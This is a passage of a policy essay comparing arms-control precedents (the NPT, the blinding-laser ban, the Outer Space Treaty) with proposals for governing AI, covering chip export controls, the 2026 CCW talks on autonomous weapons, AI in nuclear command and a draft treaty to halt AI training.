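Proposals against misuse borrow mainly from the NPT. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would threaten China as well as the United States. Although the United States and the Soviet Union were aiming missiles at each other, they cooperated on the NPT for a similar reason.

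The plan has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips, much as they track enriched uranium, to keep smugglers from diverting them. Companies would protect their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, against theft. They would also build in safeguards to keep customers from getting help with a weapon. The plan does not depend on models being misaligned, since an obedient model would be more useful to a terrorist than an unreliable one. It relies more on national laws and export controls than on a treaty.

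*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, comes closer to a treaty. Under the proposal, named after the American Atoms for Peace program, the United States and its allies would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with countries that accepted the rules, and keep chips from outsiders who might undermine these efforts. Sharing benefits in return for accepting rules resembles the NPT's offer of civilian technology, and the limits on outsiders resemble the chemical treaty's trade restrictions.

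O'Keefe's plan has not become a treaty, and the United States has mostly acted alone. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and Russia could buy almost none. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

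Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that were smuggled or that Chinese users access remotely. An export ban on hardware does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in another country. A treaty could require the country hosting the chips to check who is renting them.

These proposals also aim to keep dangerous AI from both terrorists and China. China has good reason to help with the first aim but no reason to help with the second. A resolution that the UN Security Council passed unanimously in 2004 may be a better model than the NPT for dealing with terrorism. It requires every state to prevent private groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it took effect without needing ratification. But it leaves enforcement to each government, and some have done little.

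### Could the laser ban be copied?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing such weapons in 2013. In a 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic urged them to ban the weapons in a new protocol, as they had banned blinding lasers twenty years earlier. The two groups said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, so a ban could still be pre-emptive.

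Part of the argument rested on the Martens Clause, a rule from 1899 that protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers a particular weapon. Opponents of blinding lasers had used this language, and Human Rights Watch applied it to machines that decide whom to kill. Such machines would have no compassion, and they would struggle to tell a fighter from a civilian or to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. They could also spread quickly. More than 3,000 AI and robotics experts had warned that July that autonomous weapons could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would need no rare materials.

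Crootof replied that the laser ban was a poor precedent. Drawing on two historical studies, she listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have another way to do the same job, if they have not yet adopted the weapon, and if others can identify violations. She judged that only one of the twelve, concern among campaigners, clearly favored a ban on autonomous weapons. The weapons could go where a soldier would not survive and react faster than any person, and some were already in use.

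Human Rights Watch had acknowledged that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have, and concluded that this made a ban more urgent. That is a reasonable moral argument, but it does not answer Crootof's point that armies rarely give up revolutionary weapons.

The two weapons also differ in what a ban would have to define. The laser protocol covers lasers designed to blind, and a weapon's design is at least partly visible in its hardware. But autonomy can be a software setting. An update might allow a drone whose operator approves every strike to attack without approval, and the drone would look the same.

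Some objections to autonomous weapons assume that people might fail to control them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). He also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This second ban would apply even if the operator had full control and the weapon killed exactly the people the operator intended.

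### Preparing a text

In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature." The Dutch chair produced a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

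The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The United States and Russia had heavily weakened it, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The following month, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The General Assembly decides by majority and its resolutions do not bind states, so supporting one commits a state to less than accepting a treaty would.

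In a working paper on 4 November, the American government proposed that the experts work for five more years on a non-binding instrument. According to Edwards, the government argued that existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, that voluntary rules could be updated faster as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. The government also argued that autonomy can protect civilians, because a weapon with autonomous functions may follow the law better than one without them.

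The claim that autonomy could spare civilians is plausible for some weapons. A missile that could recognize a bus in its path and turn away would be better than one that could not. This is a good argument against banning all autonomy, but a weaker one against a rule that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and regulates the rest. The claim that existing law is enough also came up in the laser talks, where governments settled a similar dispute with a treaty.

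### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026. The CCW's 128 members had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block negotiations.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, so delegates continued informally.

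Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Løvold reports that a clear majority initially supported a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This was the coalition's own count, not a vote, and Jurist describes the 98 as supporting binding rules or being open to negotiating them. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gives a similar figure of around 100. The coalition also claims 130 supporters worldwide, more than the total membership of the CCW.

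The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted them too. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

Løvold, who favors a treaty, describes how the proposed text changed.

| Time | What the draft told states to do |
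|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol," mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including "prohibitions and restrictions" |
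| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By 2:00 on Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty had given up the promise of a binding result. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions," and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Delegates announced the deal at 4:30.

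The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Adopting a protocol will again need consensus, so either the United States or Russia could still block it.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward." In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones governments may regulate. His description of the result is partly justified, because the experts' task has grown from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, but states have not committed to any particular content. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. A diplomat from a country that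 wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse."

### Why 98 supporters were not enough

Twenty-five countries supported a laser protocol in January 1995, and the CCW adopted one that October. In 2026, almost four times as many countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons but did not get negotiations. The main difference is how much the opponents wanted the weapon. The United States, the only open opponent in 1995, changed its mind and canceled a rifle-mounted laser of doubtful value. In October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

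It may also be too late for a pre-emptive ban. Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Mahmood says the Ukrainian drones that damaged three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex were autonomous weapons guided by AI. Outsiders often cannot confirm such claims, because a system that helps a person choose a target can look much like one that chooses the target itself. Even so, armies now have experience with these systems, and have staff and suppliers who depend on them.

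Some observers want to move negotiations out of the CCW, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaigns against landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. They advised the last of these campaigns to change the institution it works through, its arguments and the kind of rule it seeks.

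A separate treaty could set clear rules without Russian or American consent, and it might create some stigma against the weapons. But it would probably begin without the armies that most want them. It could also lose members later. Five European countries left the mine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A country facing an enemy's autonomous drones would have a similar reason to leave a treaty that banned its own.

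### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Rules on AI in nuclear command address the stability concern. A government could use AI to detect an attack, recommend a response or launch missiles without a human decision. Automatic launch is the easiest of these uses to ban by agreement, because no government wants a computer error to start a nuclear war. The American and Soviet governments set up their direct communications link and agreed to report accidents for the same reason.

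The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in Lima in November 2024, which was notable because China had avoided most nuclear talks with the United States. But their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It covers the decision to use the weapons but does not limit AI in the systems that inform that decision.

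The omission matters because a person can keep the final decision and still have little real choice. Suppose an AI warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If a real attack occurs on one day in a million, the chance that a given alarm is real is about:

1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1 percent

An official might be told only that the system is right 99.99 percent of the time, and would have a few minutes to decide. In 1983, Petrov doubted the warning on his screen because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. If an AI system had already combined all the evidence into one recommendation, a duty officer might have less to question.

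Outsiders would also struggle to verify a ban on automatic launch. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, could let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if a nuclear attack cut off the leadership. Its details did not become widely known in the West until 1993. Perimeter still depended on people, but a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might be tempted to automate the crew's decision too. The temptation is greatest in the countries most worried about a surprise attack, whose rivals would most want reassurance.

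The 2026 NPT review conference was an obvious place to turn these statements into a commitment by all five recognized nuclear powers, but according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), it failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Even an agreed final document would have been a political commitment without legal force. The United States, China and Russia have agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk, which may be a better setting because a rule against automatic launch depends mainly on those three accepting it.

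### Can one country own the future of AI?

The Outer Space Treaty is the usual model for the sovereignty concern. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, an essay for the Bennett Institute at Cambridge, calls it an inspiration for people who want AI to benefit the whole world. Governments agreed on it during the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon, so Harding argues that international tension and uncertainty about a technology need not prevent agreement. Harding considers the treaty's limited scope a strength, because negotiators settled a few principles instead of waiting until they could foresee every problem. Harding also gives political leaders much of the credit, especially President Kennedy, whose promise of a Moon landing made governments think about rules.

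Harding accepts that parts of the treaty are outdated. Its negotiators did not expect private companies to explore space, and it offers little help with debris or conflict between satellites. The lack of planning for companies is especially relevant to AI, where companies already lead. Countries still dispute whether companies can own what they mine on the Moon, so Harding overstates the treaty's success in saying it settled that space belongs to the world and not to any nation or company.

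The treaty also had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce. Neither superpower knew who would reach the Moon first, so each gained from a rule that protected the loser. The United States currently leads in AI and may see less need for such protection. AI is also not a territory, so a ban on claiming it would mean little. A rule against domination would instead have to limit what governments do with AI, such as disabling another country's defenses or manipulating its elections.

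China proposed language of this kind in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs or endanger their sovereignty, and opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. It is a political statement with no inspections or penalties. It also serves China's interests, because it amounts to a complaint about American chip controls.

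The complaint shows a conflict between two kinds of AI rule. A government worried about misuse may want to deny advanced chips to countries it does not trust, but those countries may regard the denial as domination. The NPT eased a similar conflict by promising civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and O'Keefe's plan to share AI's benefits aims to do the same. The plan would work only if those countries found the benefits as valuable as developing AI themselves.

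### The White House accord

Companies have made promises faster than states, partly because they did not have to negotiate with foreign governments or wait for ratification. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). The accord provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits to reduce the risk that models will help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

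The accord binds no state, and even its signatories have no legal obligation to follow it. It also leaves out autonomous weapons, as Mahmood complains. An American company could pass every audit and still sell targeting software to the Pentagon. A foreign government would also have little reason to trust audits arranged only by the companies and the White House.

The AI audits could still help prepare for a treaty, as trial inspections at chemical plants did, if auditors learn what they need to see and which secrets they can leave alone. But unlike the chemical companies at the time, the AI companies don't expect a treaty to follow, and their promises could give governments an excuse not to seek one.

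### A halt that starts from misalignment

The most detailed draft of a binding AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China and forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

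The limits on chips and training work together. At the H100 rate used earlier, 16 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to perform 10^24. The owner of one small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule but could not easily complete a forbidden run.

Scher and colleagues designed these rules mainly because they fear that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity. They argue that a halt would also reduce the dangers of misuse, war and mass unemployment, so "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment." The drawbacks they list include the loss of useful AI that would otherwise be built, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and the loss of the American technological lead. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

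Most other reasons for supporting the halt point to something milder. A government that feared only terrorists could ask companies to protect their strongest models while continuing to improve them. One that feared an arms race might prefer equal limits for both sides. One that feared foreign domination would want restrictions on the leader but might resist a freeze on its own efforts to catch up. These governments could sign the same treaty and then disagree about when to relax it. The draft would end the halt once experts agreed on how to align superintelligence, but even then someone could order an obedient system to attack.

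### The case for winning the race first

If AI reliably does what its owner wants, being ahead in developing it is valuable. Such AI could speed up medical research and economic growth, help defend a country, and find weaknesses in an enemy's forces. On this view, democratic governments should try to build it before authoritarian rivals do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, restrict its adversaries' access and use AI to gain military superiority, then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported its aims. Amodei treats limits on rivals as a way to win the race and negotiate from strength, while Scher and colleagues reject racing as too dangerous. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced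 AI, according to Mahmood.

Some American policy hawks now want to widen the US lead in AI before talking to China. Mahmood gives estimates that American companies are six to twelve months ahead and that China produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States. The hawks would close loopholes in export controls and extend the lead by up to two years. They expect China to accept a deal sooner rather than face a more lopsided one later.

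Early nuclear history gives reason to doubt this plan. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have kept it behind the United States during the transition to international control, and tested its own bomb three years later. China might likewise put more effort into making its own chips. If the plan worked, the United States would also have less incentive to negotiate, because with a two-year lead it would have more to lose from equal limits.

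Mahmood sees a broader obstacle, arguing that past arms agreements succeeded only when the rivals were roughly equal or the weaker side had concluded that it could not win. The American and Russian limits on long-range weapons support this because they set the same ceilings for both sides. But Mahmood goes too far in claiming that unequal states have never agreed to restrict the weaker one's development of a critical technology. In the naval treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan renounced the treaty in 1934, so the example also shows how resentment can undo an unequal bargain.

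Opponents of limits also complain that a treaty would preserve the current leaders' advantage and reward cheats. India made the first complaint about the NPT, and countries without large AI companies could make it about any cap on training. The Soviet biological weapons program is evidence for the second. An American company with auditors and whistleblowers would find it hard to hide a forbidden project, while an authoritarian government might hide one for years.

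Cheating is most dangerous where a small secret project could produce a decisive advantage. The risk of cheating is a weaker objection to a ban on automatic nuclear launch, because a country that broke the ban would mainly increase the risk of an accidental war in which it would suffer too. Limits on training need much better verification, and the United States would also have to judge how long its lead would last without them. If China were likely to catch up within a year anyway, the United States would give up much less by accepting limits than hawks suppose.
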